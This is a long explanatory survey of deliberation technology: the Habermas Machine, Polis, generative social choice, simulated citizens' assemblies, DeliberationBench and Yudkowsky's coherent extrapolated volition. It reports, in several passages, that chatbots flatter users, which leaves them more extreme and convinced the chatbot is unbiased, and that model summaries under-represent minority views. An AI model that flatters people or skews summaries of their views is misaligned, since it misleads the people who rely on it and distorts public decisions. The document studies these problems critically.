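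Working in stages makes the process easier to inspect but could let a minority control the result. If each stage simply followed its majority, six people at a table would control its statement, six such tables would control a cluster, and six such clusters would control the result, so in the worst case 216 people (6 × 6 × 6) out of 1,000 could decide the outcome. The danger is smaller than this because the machine looks for common ground and doesn't only count votes, but a majority can still choose between its drafts. Seating people at random would make control by a minority very unlikely. The team had not tested the staged method when they proposed it.

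Habermolt's agents write and rank statements for their owners. This is a step towards simulated deliberation, in which a model predicts what a discussion would have produced.

### Polis

Polis, open-source software from 2014, handles large groups without any language model. The organisers set a topic, and participants submit comments of up to 140 characters. Other participants can agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply. Connor (2026) explains in *Computing consensus* that Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment, where 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass. A statistical technique called principal component analysis compresses the columns into a few dimensions that capture most of the variation between people. The software can then plot each person as a point on a map and group nearby points.

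Polis looks for comments that every group supports, however large or small the groups are. One of its scores multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a comment. Suppose that 100 residents fall into a group of 60, mostly drivers, and a group of 40, mostly bus passengers:

| Comment | Drivers who agree | Passengers who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the full bus lane | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
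| Keep every parking space | 85% | 15% | 0.13 |
| Buses should run on time | 90% | 95% | 0.86 |
| The school crossing needs a light | 88% | 92% | 0.81 |

Keeping every parking space might win a referendum, since 57 per cent of residents support it, but its score is low because most passengers reject it. Punctual buses and the school crossing score highest. The results show that residents agree on more than they perhaps realised, but don't settle whether the town should build the lane.

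A Dutch civic association had a similar experience. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told Connor, an anthropologist at Leiden University, that Polis had identified "consensus" among statements with no substantive connection. The association gave up on the software after one trial. Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". In her view, people reach a consensus by talking, and software that searches for one in a table of votes treats political conflict as noise. Her article doesn't establish how often users are disappointed, because she based her analysis on the developers' public statements, published data and press coverage, and de la Rive Box is the only public critic of this kind she found. Taiwan's government has used Polis frequently. But the bus lane example suggests that she is right about one limit, since a method that rewards agreement across groups tends to favour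 questions on which the groups already agree.

Polis's ban on replies shows how a technical choice can settle a political question, because a resident who votes on sixty short comments never has to answer an objection. Colin Megill, one of the founders, has said that the ban draws in the majority who read online discussions but never write, and that removing replies "gets you a matrix", which machines are good at analysing.

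The organisation behind Polis has also experimented with adding a language model. Its developers had Claude sort comments from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, into topics, summarise the level of agreement on each, and write new comments likely to win consensus. They worried that the summaries might be wrong, so they imagined asking participants to vote on the new comments as a check. However, participants could approve a pleasant new comment even if the summary behind it was inaccurate. Connor contrasts this check with the Habermas Machine, whose participants criticise the group statement directly.

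Connor doesn't measure bias in such summaries. According to Enríquez and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' summaries systematically under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the contributions. In the Habermas Machine's results, by contrast, minorities ended up with slightly too much weight. One possible reason is that, unlike an ordinary summary, the machine runs a simulated election in which every member has a ranking. A town could cheaply test whether the order matters by shuffling the contributions, running the summary again and publishing both versions.

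In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) imagine a table like that of Polis, with a row for every person in the world, to record which futures people want. They take no position on how to combine the rows into a decision, which is the step where Arrow's theorem applies.

### Generative social choice

A town may learn more from a few statements that each represent a fair share of its residents than from a single statement that offends nobody. In 2023 Sara Fish and colleagues proposed a method for finding such statements, called generative social choice. It is "generative" because a language model writes new statements, so people aren't limited to a preset list of options.

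Suppose the town wants four statements to represent 100 residents. The method assigns 25 residents to each statement. The list is fair unless there is a group of 25 or more residents who would all rate some missing statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level.

If 75 residents are drivers who each like several statements in favour of parking, and the other 25 depend on the bus, the four most popular statements would all be about parking. Each bus passenger would rate her assigned statement at most 2 out of 10, but all 25 would give at least 8 to "Run the lane at rush hour so that we can get to work". The list is therefore unfair. If the town replaces one of the parking statements with that one and assigns the passengers to it, they no longer have a complaint, and the 75 drivers still have three statements. If there were only ten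 passengers, the condition would guarantee them nothing, because a group must make up at least a quarter of the town to be entitled to one of four statements.

To build the list, a language model looks for a statement that about 25 residents would all rate highly. The procedure assigns those residents to that statement, then repeats the search among the rest. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model finds the best statement each time and predicts ratings correctly, which no existing model always does. In an early trial on how chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans said that a list of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. The result is encouraging, but the subject was not very divisive.

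Unlike an assembly, the method doesn't choose a policy. The council would receive three versions of the case for parking and one version of the case for the bus, and would still have to decide.

### AI as a facilitator

In their position paper, Enríquez and colleagues favour AI that finds agreement among positions people have written themselves, as Polis does, and are wary of AI that writes the consensus, as the Habermas Machine does. They think the second kind risks replacing the discussion it is supposed to help. The two kinds differ less than they seem to, because participants in the Habermas Machine rank and criticise its drafts, but a busy person may well accept fluent wording that she would never have chosen.

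They want designers to preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance to contribute, and support active citizenship without replacing it. AI would prompt people to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic, group and summarise thousands of contributions, and keep discussions civil. The cost of each extra participant would be mostly computing, which has become roughly ten times cheaper each year for work of the same quality.

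Some experiments support parts of this plan. In one study, a language model suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages in political arguments, and the conversations improved without changing anyone's opinion on the policy. In an experiment by Enríquez himself, a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for their views and offered no facts of its own. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they considered other perspectives rather than because their arguments improved. On platforms such as Stanford's, software gives each speaker a timed turn, which is a simpler way to keep participants from dominating than using a language model.

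According to the paper, these components have worked in carefully designed settings but may not work reliably elsewhere. Chatbots also tend to flatter. People who talk to one that agrees with them become more extreme and more certain, and they regard it as unbiased. Participants could therefore rate a bad facilitator highly. Enríquez and colleagues want developers to judge these systems by the quality of the deliberation instead of user satisfaction, to offer several options instead of one recommendation, and to leave AI assistance off unless people ask for it.

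Someone has to enforce those rules. Weinberg (2026), writing for Carnegie California, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation with AI. A town council that can't tell whether its software drops minority views will have to rely on the supplier's assurances.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious recent proposal would use an assembly to help slow down AI. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the improvement of AI models, and Altman agreed within hours. Each promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access to his company's systems that employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that such promises won't stop the race, because each company fears the others and the US and Chinese governments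 fear each other.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag while someone else chases a hare gets nothing. A hunter should then wait only if the chance that all the others will stay is above 75 per cent. With four companions who each independently have a 90 per cent chance of staying, that chance is about 66 per cent, so he should go for the hare. If each companion is 95 per cent likely to stay, it rises to about 81 per cent, and he should wait. The hunters don't need to be forced to cooperate if they have good enough reason to trust one another.

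Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Evaluators engaged by the labs and applying the labs' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

The argument works only if each government prefers a safe, shared slowdown to a lead over its rival. A government that values the lead at 5 and the slowdown at 4 will race even when it is certain that the other side would wait, so using a witness to remove mistrust would not stop it. The essay's evidence that the players would prefer to slow down together comes mostly from statements by company leaders, and companies have reasons to sound cautious in public.

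Independence would also be hard to achieve. An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. Both governments would have to let organisers contact and freely brief their citizens, and would have to leave those citizens alone afterwards. The members could not inspect an AI system themselves, so someone would have to choose technical evaluators whom both governments trusted. An August 2026 forum post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, offers a more workable division of labour, in which specialists diagnose an emergency, while the assembly sets limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly and later judges whether they kept to them.

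In a 2023 article, Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota called for a worldwide process. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) sets out a timetable in three tiers. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, combined with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the result.

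There are precedents for the size of the first two tiers. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality held small online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. But the companies decided what to do with the answers, as with the public's contributions to Claude's constitution. Chatbot users are also not a random sample of humanity, and the chatbots may distort what people tell them. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found that answers from 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in a survey of 88 countries, and a narrower range of moral views than exists in the world.

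She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That correction often took more than a century, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Her better safeguard is that the slower tiers could overrule the first tier before its draft became entrenched. That requires governments to pay for those tiers even if the companies' draft has already become the working standard.

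Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described a global assembly that organisers were setting up, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizens' deliberation part of international talks on AI. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on random selection and deliberation, partly because AI labs have funded work on these ideas. Parties, unions and protest movements also shape what the public wants, and they can put pressure on a government that ignores them.

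A global assembly would have no means of its own to enforce its decisions. Landemore compares its constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration, but campaigners cite it and governments face some consequences for flouting it. She suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of AI chips. The governments that control the chips, including the United States, would have to agree to withhold them.

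## Predicting what people would think after learning and discussion

A town doesn't have enough money or volunteers to hold a citizens' assembly on every question. It could instead try to predict what residents would think if they studied a question and talked it over. Political scientists have made such predictions from survey data since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have used language models to simulate the discussion.

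### Informed-opinion estimates

The political scientist Larry Bartels compared how Americans voted in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with how they would have voted if "fully informed". His 1996 study "Uninformed Votes", which he describes in *How smart is the American voter?*, estimated the informed votes from those of better-informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics. Scott Althaus later applied the same idea to opinions about policy.

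The method needs a survey that records each person's opinion, demographic characteristics such as age and income, and score on a quiz about political facts. Researchers fit a regression that predicts opinion from the demographic characteristics and the quiz score. They then set everyone's score to the maximum in the model, leave the demographic characteristics unchanged, and average the new predictions.

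Suppose the town is considering free bus travel. Half of its adults are poorer and half are richer, and half of each group did well on the quiz.

| | Support among the less informed | Support among the well informed | Actual support | Informed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Richer half | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Whole town | 55% | 35% | 45% | 35% |

The regression for these figures is

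support = 60 − 20K − 10R

where K is 1 for a well-informed person and R is 1 for a richer one, and both are otherwise 0. Setting K to 1 for everybody gives 40 per cent in the poorer half and 30 per cent in the richer half, or 35 per cent overall. A real model would also let the effect of knowledge differ between groups, since the same facts may push a tenant and a landlord in opposite directions.

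This method differs from counting only the well informed, which would give richer people extra weight because they tend to do better on such quizzes. If 80 per cent of the richer half of the town were well informed but only 20 per cent of the poorer half, four fifths of the well informed would come from the richer half, and 32 per cent of the well informed would support free buses. The informed estimate would still be 35 per cent, because each half of the town keeps its full weight. The method can also restore some of the weight that less-informed people lose in ordinary polls by answering "no opinion" more often.

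Bartels found that uninformed voters' mistakes didn't cancel out in a large electorate, contrary to what some political scientists had hoped. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate was about ten percentage points away from the prediction for the same voter if fully informed, and incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. But later work that also modelled turnout found that more knowledge would mainly bring people to the polls and strengthen their existing leanings, and that the few changed votes would largely cancel out. Althaus found that the public looked more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

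### What a quiz score leaves out

The step from "informed people think this" to "people would think this if informed" may fail because knowledge is not randomly distributed. Suppose that, in the poorer half, 30 per cent of homeowners support free buses, because they would pay the local tax that funds them, and 70 per cent of tenants do. Suppose also that three quarters of the well informed own their homes, compared with a quarter of the less informed, and that knowledge has no effect on anyone's opinion. Support is then 40 per cent among the well informed and 60 per cent among the less informed, as in the table, but teaching every tenant the answers to the quiz would leave overall support at 50 per cent. A researcher who recorded home ownership could correct for it, but people who follow politics also differ from others in ways that surveys rarely record, such as how much they trust the council.

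The choice of quiz questions can also affect who counts as "informed" in the same survey. Questions about the council's budget would pick out people who think about what free buses cost, while questions about the timetable would pick out people who ride the buses.

Learning in a discussion also differs from the knowledge a quiz measures. Someone who can name the transport minister has probably followed politics for years. A member of an assembly spends a few days on one question, and some of what she learns, such as what the fare means to another member, would not appear on any quiz. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge described people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living with each option. A high quiz score indicates far less knowledge than that.

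The town could address the first problem with an experiment. It could send the relevant facts to one random sample of residents, send nothing to a second random sample, and survey both. Home ownership could not explain the difference between the two groups, so the town would be measuring the effect of learning instead of inferring it, though somebody would still have to choose the facts.

### Brennan's proposal

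Jason Brennan, an American philosopher and prominent critic of democracy, would use estimates of informed opinion to make decisions. Under his "enlightened preference voting", every adult could vote, but would also give their demographic details and take a short quiz on basic political facts. The government would calculate what the public would have chosen if everyone had got a perfect score, and enact that choice. Brennan has suggested that randomly chosen citizens could decide what goes in the quiz. He presents the scheme as an answer to the objection that giving informed people more power would favour the rich, and the arithmetic above supports him on that point.

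The scheme could still reverse a majority's decision. If 55 per cent voted for free buses and the informed estimate was 45 per cent, the town would keep its fares. The estimate for the poorer half can change from 40 per cent to 50 depending on whether the model includes home ownership, so the statistician's choice of variables may determine the result.

People would also prepare for the quiz. Suppose half of the less-informed residents in each group memorise the answers without changing their minds about buses. The model now counts them as well informed, and the estimate rises from 35 per cent to about 42 per cent. If everyone memorised the answers, the estimate would equal the ordinary vote, and the town would have paid for an expensive quiz that made no difference to the result.

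Brennan could fairly reply that an ordinary election gives full weight to votes based on a misprinted leaflet, and that every voting rule affects the result. These are good reasons to calculate informed estimates, but weaker reasons to obey them. A council could publish the estimate alongside the poll and treat a large gap between them as a sign that the question needs real deliberation.

### Leike's simulated mini-public

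Language models offer another way to predict considered preferences, because they can produce arguments as well as percentages. Jan Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, set out a plan for "simulated deliberative democracy". Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, was thinking mainly of chatbots, which face far more questions about values than any assembly could discuss. His plan has these steps:

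1. Collect questions on which reasonable people disagree because of their values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to help them find and understand the facts. Record the discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape her views.
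3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given what she wrote about herself.
4. For a new question, run many copies of the model, each with a different background, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions into an answer.
5. Keep checking a sample of the answers against real people. This works only if the simulated backgrounds belong to actual people who can hold the same discussion.

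Leike thought that a simulated mini-public might finish within minutes or hours instead of weeks or months. He imagined a button beside each chatbot answer that a user could press to object. This would start a simulated mini-public, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the mini-public disagreed with the chatbot, people could review the case and use it in training.

He considered several ways to combine the conclusions, including quadratic voting, since a simulation can forbid voters to trade favours. The simulation's operators could also make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than the people they imitate, but it would then predict those people's decisions less accurately.

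Leike listed many of the plan's weaknesses himself. Most people would not take part, few would understand the technology, and models reproduce stereotypes. If a decision went wrong, engineers could inspect the discussion and adjust the system, but nobody would be to blame because no person had made the decision. He also expected models to have trouble imitating how people change their minds, which is the main thing deliberation adds to a survey. He wanted real people to take part in all important decisions and offered the simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest.

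### Experiments since 2023

Several teams have since tried parts of this plan, but none of the experiments described below included its second step, training a model on recorded discussions among people.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a simulated citizens' assembly to change a model's preferences. For each question about which of two outcomes was better, they used census data and party affiliation to describe ten imaginary Americans, and had Llama 3.3 70B play them all. According to the paper, a randomly chosen member spoke for one to three sentences in each of two turns, and then all ten voted. The team then trained a smaller model on the results. On questions outside the training set, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7 to 79.6 per cent.

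The experiment shows that training can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target. The researchers scored the model against the simulated assembly, so the result isn't evidence that the target resembled the judgement of any real citizens. If the larger model misrepresented Americans, the smaller one learned to misrepresent them in the same way.

Simulated people may also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues, whose experiments were discussed earlier, first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing imaginary people wrote rules for groups of AI systems. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The team had to have agents divide a fixed budget instead, so that more money for one priority meant less for another.

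When 746 real people joined the budget exercise, the average participant reallocated 15.4 per cent of her budget after taking part in a discussion herself, and 13.9 per cent after an agent had spoken for her. Some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency, but the results suggest that an agent briefed beforehand may be arguing for a view its owner is about to revise. The study did not test whether an agent could predict the revision.

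In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of changed beliefs more directly. In an earlier experiment, 341 people rated how much they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. The researchers built a digital twin of each person from demographic facts and a personality test, showed it the same ratings, and repeated this with 12 openly available models.

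They measured conformity as the correlation between how far the others' average was from a person's first rating and how far that person then moved. A high correlation means that people tend to move towards the group. The correlation was about 0.32 for the humans and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly higher for eight. The twins' changes of belief corresponded only weakly to those of the people they simulated, and larger models weren't reliably better at matching them. The twins had little personal information to work with. Two thirds of the statements were also false, so some models may have failed to simulate a mistaken person because they recognised the statement as false.

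### Six models and a real Deliberative Poll

The most informative test so far uses newer models to simulate a real deliberation. In 2017 South Korea held a Deliberative Poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey, chosen so that the group matched the real panel on age, sex and initial opinion. They gave each agent its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The team repeated the exercise with six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5.

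| Share in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side | Real panel | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% | 89.0% |
| After the information stage | 59.3% | 34.0% | 63.3% |
| After the discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% | 49.1% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. Assuming that nobody would change their mind would have given an error of 2.2 points, while the best model was off by about 10. When the researchers asked the models directly, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming, so missing information about the outcome doesn't explain the failure.

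A separate part of the study shows why a convincing transcript is poor evidence. In debates on other Korean policy questions, between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides, gave reasons and responded to one another. The researchers then ran the same agents in "sealed monologues", in which each saw only its own earlier contributions. With five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions as in the debates. Two other AI models rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Most of the apparent persuasion therefore did not come from the other participants.

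The nuclear-power agents were also less likely to switch sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When the researchers attributed it to the agent's own previous turn, between 81 and 93 per cent switched. The twins in Proma and colleagues' experiment made the opposite error and followed the group too readily. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models were different, but they make it unlikely that one standard correction would fix every simulation.

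In some respects, the Korean test gave the models a worse chance than Leike's plan would. They had five facts about each person, which is much less than two pages about a person's life. They deliberated in three rounds of text, which is much less than three days with experts and moderators, and their step-by-step reasoning was switched off. A model that had learned from recorded deliberations might do better. The results are evidence against the simple version, in which a government describes its citizens to a commercial model and has the simulated citizens talk.

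Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to find arguments. The number of distinct reasons their agents gave nearly doubled during the debate, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. A town could use a list of these reasons to look for gaps in an assembly's briefing, and a useless argument on the list would do little harm. The researchers had no record of the arguments real people would make, so they couldn't test whether the agents had missed any important ones.

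### DeliberationBench

Another approach keeps real participants but replaces their discussion partners with language models. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of them discussed one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The researchers compared the average change of opinion on each proposal with the change in four Deliberative Polls held by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab between 2019 and 2023.

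Proposals that had gained support in the Deliberative Polls also tended to gain support after the chats, which averaged ten minutes. The association was statistically significant for both American political issues and questions about how chatbots should behave. The control group showed no such pattern, so the content of the conversation probably mattered. The six models had very similar effects.

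The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the Deliberative Polls, but it did not shrink after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' flattery may be the reason, though they didn't test this.

The benchmark is meant to judge whether a chatbot's influence on its users is healthy, not to forecast deliberations. A significant association also doesn't mean that the chats accurately predict the result for any single proposal. But the finding suggests that a town that can't afford an assembly could run a cheaper experiment, in which a random sample of residents question a chatbot about free buses and the town measures how their opinions change. The experiment would involve real residents, and the town could compare its results with an assembly's on a few questions before relying on it.

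### Predicting a deliberation before it happens

These studies suggest that anyone who wants to govern by predicted judgements should publish the prediction before a real deliberation, then compare it with the result. Predicting past deliberations is a weaker test because a model's training data may include reports of them, and because researchers who know the result can keep adjusting a simulation until it fits. The prediction should cover each major group as well as the total. It should also be more accurate than two simpler methods, assuming that nobody changes their mind and using an ordinary informed-opinion estimate.

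Two assemblies can reach different results on the same question by chance, so the town should hold two assemblies on some of the test questions to measure this variation. If a prediction is at least as close to each assembly's result as the two results are to each other, it is about as accurate as can be expected.

Suppose the administration wants to settle 500 questions by simulation. An independent office draws 20 of them at random, and real mini-publics deliberate on those. If the simulation predicts all 20 decisions correctly, the random draw makes that evidence of its accuracy on the other 480, but far from proof. A system that gets 14 per cent of such questions wrong would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on 20. With that error rate, it would get about 67 of the remaining 480 wrong, and the town would not know which ones.

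Random testing doesn't help with a new kind of question. Testing the town's simulation on buses, parking and school meals gives little evidence of how well it would predict residents' considered views on whether an AI system should be allowed to own a house. No group has deliberated on anything similar, so the town has no record to compare the prediction with. It could convene an assembly, but then it wouldn't need the prediction. If it acts on the prediction instead, a later survey may not reveal a mistake, because residents may have grown used to the rule after living under it for years.

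## Coherent extrapolated volition as a basis for government

Coherent extrapolated volition is the most ambitious plan for acting on people's predicted wishes. Its predictions can't be checked against a real assembly, as a simulated mini-public's can, because they concern what people would want if they had far more knowledge and time than any assembly could give them. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the plan in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked what people should want from a superintelligent AI if they had already worked out how to make it do what they intended, though he thought working that out was the harder problem.

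Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is relevant to government because Yudkowsky meant it as a starting procedure, which would replace itself with whatever humanity turned out to want. His list of possible replacements included a legislative procedure and a constitution.

### What the procedure extrapolates

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

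CEV would model each person as they would be if they knew more, had more time and ability to think, and were more like the person they wish they were. It would also let them grow up further in the company of everyone else, because people's views depend partly on whom they talk to. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. If his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing, he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

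The AI might work from a complete readout of each brain or only from an approximate model. Yudkowsky called the calculation itself "something complicated" and did not say how to do it, but he named three quantities that it would have to track:

- Spread is uncertainty about what the extrapolated person would want. She might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can predict.
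- Muddle is self-contradiction. She would refuse the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to her present self. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument first. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

A resident who opposes the bus lane only because of the misprinted leaflet is a short distance from her volition, since the engineers' figure would change her mind. Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate further than that on another person's behalf, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's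 volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent AI required different precautions.

### Agreement, refusal and the last judge

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, or "cohered". In Yudkowsky's account, a weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent, so coherence differs from a majority vote. He gave no formula, but a toy version could multiply each group's share of the population by the strength of its wish, from 0 to 10, and by its clarity, from 0 to 1. A majority with a strength of 2 and a clarity of 0.5 would then score 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and lose to a minority with a strength of 9 and a clarity of 1, which would score 0.1 × 9 × 1 = 0.9.

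Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because people often disagree over facts or haven't thought for long enough. The best available evidence gives this modest support. In the Deliberative Polls described earlier, Democrats and Republicans moved only slightly closer together on average, though a weekend is a tiny fraction of the reflection that CEV assumes. The online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* raised the opposite possibility, that people's ideals diverge more the further they get from present reality. It suggested combining people's present wishes first and then extrapolating the result. The order could matter a great deal, and Yudkowsky's hope for agreement does not establish which order is better.

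Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Distance and spread make a prediction less reliable, and wrongly preventing something usually leaves more options open than wrongly making it happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

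He revised these rules before he published them. By his own account, within two days he saw them as suitable for a society that humanity might later choose, but not necessarily for the starting procedure. A rule that every change needs a compromise would be hard to remove, since removing it would also need a compromise.

The procedure might also work as specified and still produce something terrible. Yudkowsky therefore considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. He was not sure that a judge would be necessary, and he worried about letting people from the past veto the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition itself.

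The judge could stop the process but not edit the result. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the first attempt failed, he would let the programmers try perhaps two more times, because someone who can keep rejecting outcomes until she sees one she likes is steering the result. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4.

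### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky no longer recommends CEV for a first superintelligent AI. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article that he updated in 2023, developers should first build a system for limited tasks and use it to escape immediate danger. They might agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards, if they were extremely confident that they could give an AI a complicated goal.

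The article also presents CEV as a way for people who disagree to cooperate. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to settle it by experiment. Likewise, two groups with different values might both accept an AI that works out what everyone would want after reflection, especially before either group knows the answer. The analogy is weak on verification, which matters most to a government. Other laboratories can check an experiment by repeating it. If an AI announced humanity's extrapolated volition, the losing group could rerun the program but could not observe the reflection it was supposed to predict.

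### Reasons for extrapolating

People are often wrong about how to get what they want. If a friend asks for orange juice and the juice in the fridge is poisonous, bringing it to her does not help. This is a good reason to correct factual mistakes, but it mostly supports small extrapolations from what people say they want, as in this case, where we could also tell her about the poison and let her decide.

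Moral views have also changed in ways that most people now regard as progress. Yudkowsky mentions slavery and segregated buses, and asks which of today's normal practices will horrify later generations. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He argues that if people would predictably come to condemn a practice, it is better to find out now. But predicting that opinion will change doesn't show that the change is an improvement. Arbital accepts this and imagines a civilisation that accidentally puts itself into permanent bliss while trying to modify its brains. CEV is therefore supposed to count only the changes that come from learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better, though someone still has to judge whether a person has weighed an argument or been misled by it.

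The third reason is that present values may be unfit to make permanent. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligent AI, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. For the same reason, Yudkowsky declined to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He expected that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. The argument is strongest where the first instructions can never change. A state that can amend the instructions can address the problem more simply by keeping that power and using it when its values change.

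### Can a fully informed self speak for the actual one?

CEV resembles an older theory in moral philosophy, which holds that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. Philosophers call this informed version of her an ideal adviser. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Suppose a woman's adviser has to compare life in a convent with life as a mother of five. Sobel's main argument then runs roughly as follows:

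1. To rank the two lives correctly, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside.
2. She can learn some of this only by living the life.
3. If she lives both and remembers the first, her memories change the second. A nun who remembers raising five children doesn't have an ordinary nun's experience.
4. If she forgets the first life before starting the second, she may reach a different verdict within each, and she never has both fully in view.
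5. So no adviser is in a position to rank the two lives correctly.

The best reply challenges the demand for a judge who never errs. *Against utilitarianism*, an online analysis of Sobel's paper, points out that hardly any moral system could meet that standard, and that an adviser who is sometimes wrong or contradicts herself may still be useful. CEV can also record conflicting verdicts as spread instead of forcing them into one. This keeps the procedure workable but means it gives fewer answers. The objection is also weaker for decisions about bus lanes than for decisions such as whether people should alter their own minds, which involve choosing between ways of living that nobody can experience side by side.

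Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in a 1995 paper that Norlin (1995) reviewed. She assumes that something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about, and that a fully informed adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. To understand how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser must be able to empathise with them. The woman may have no empathy, and so no interest in what the adviser wants for her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her craves it. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. To appreciate fully both a sensitive life and an obtuse one, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

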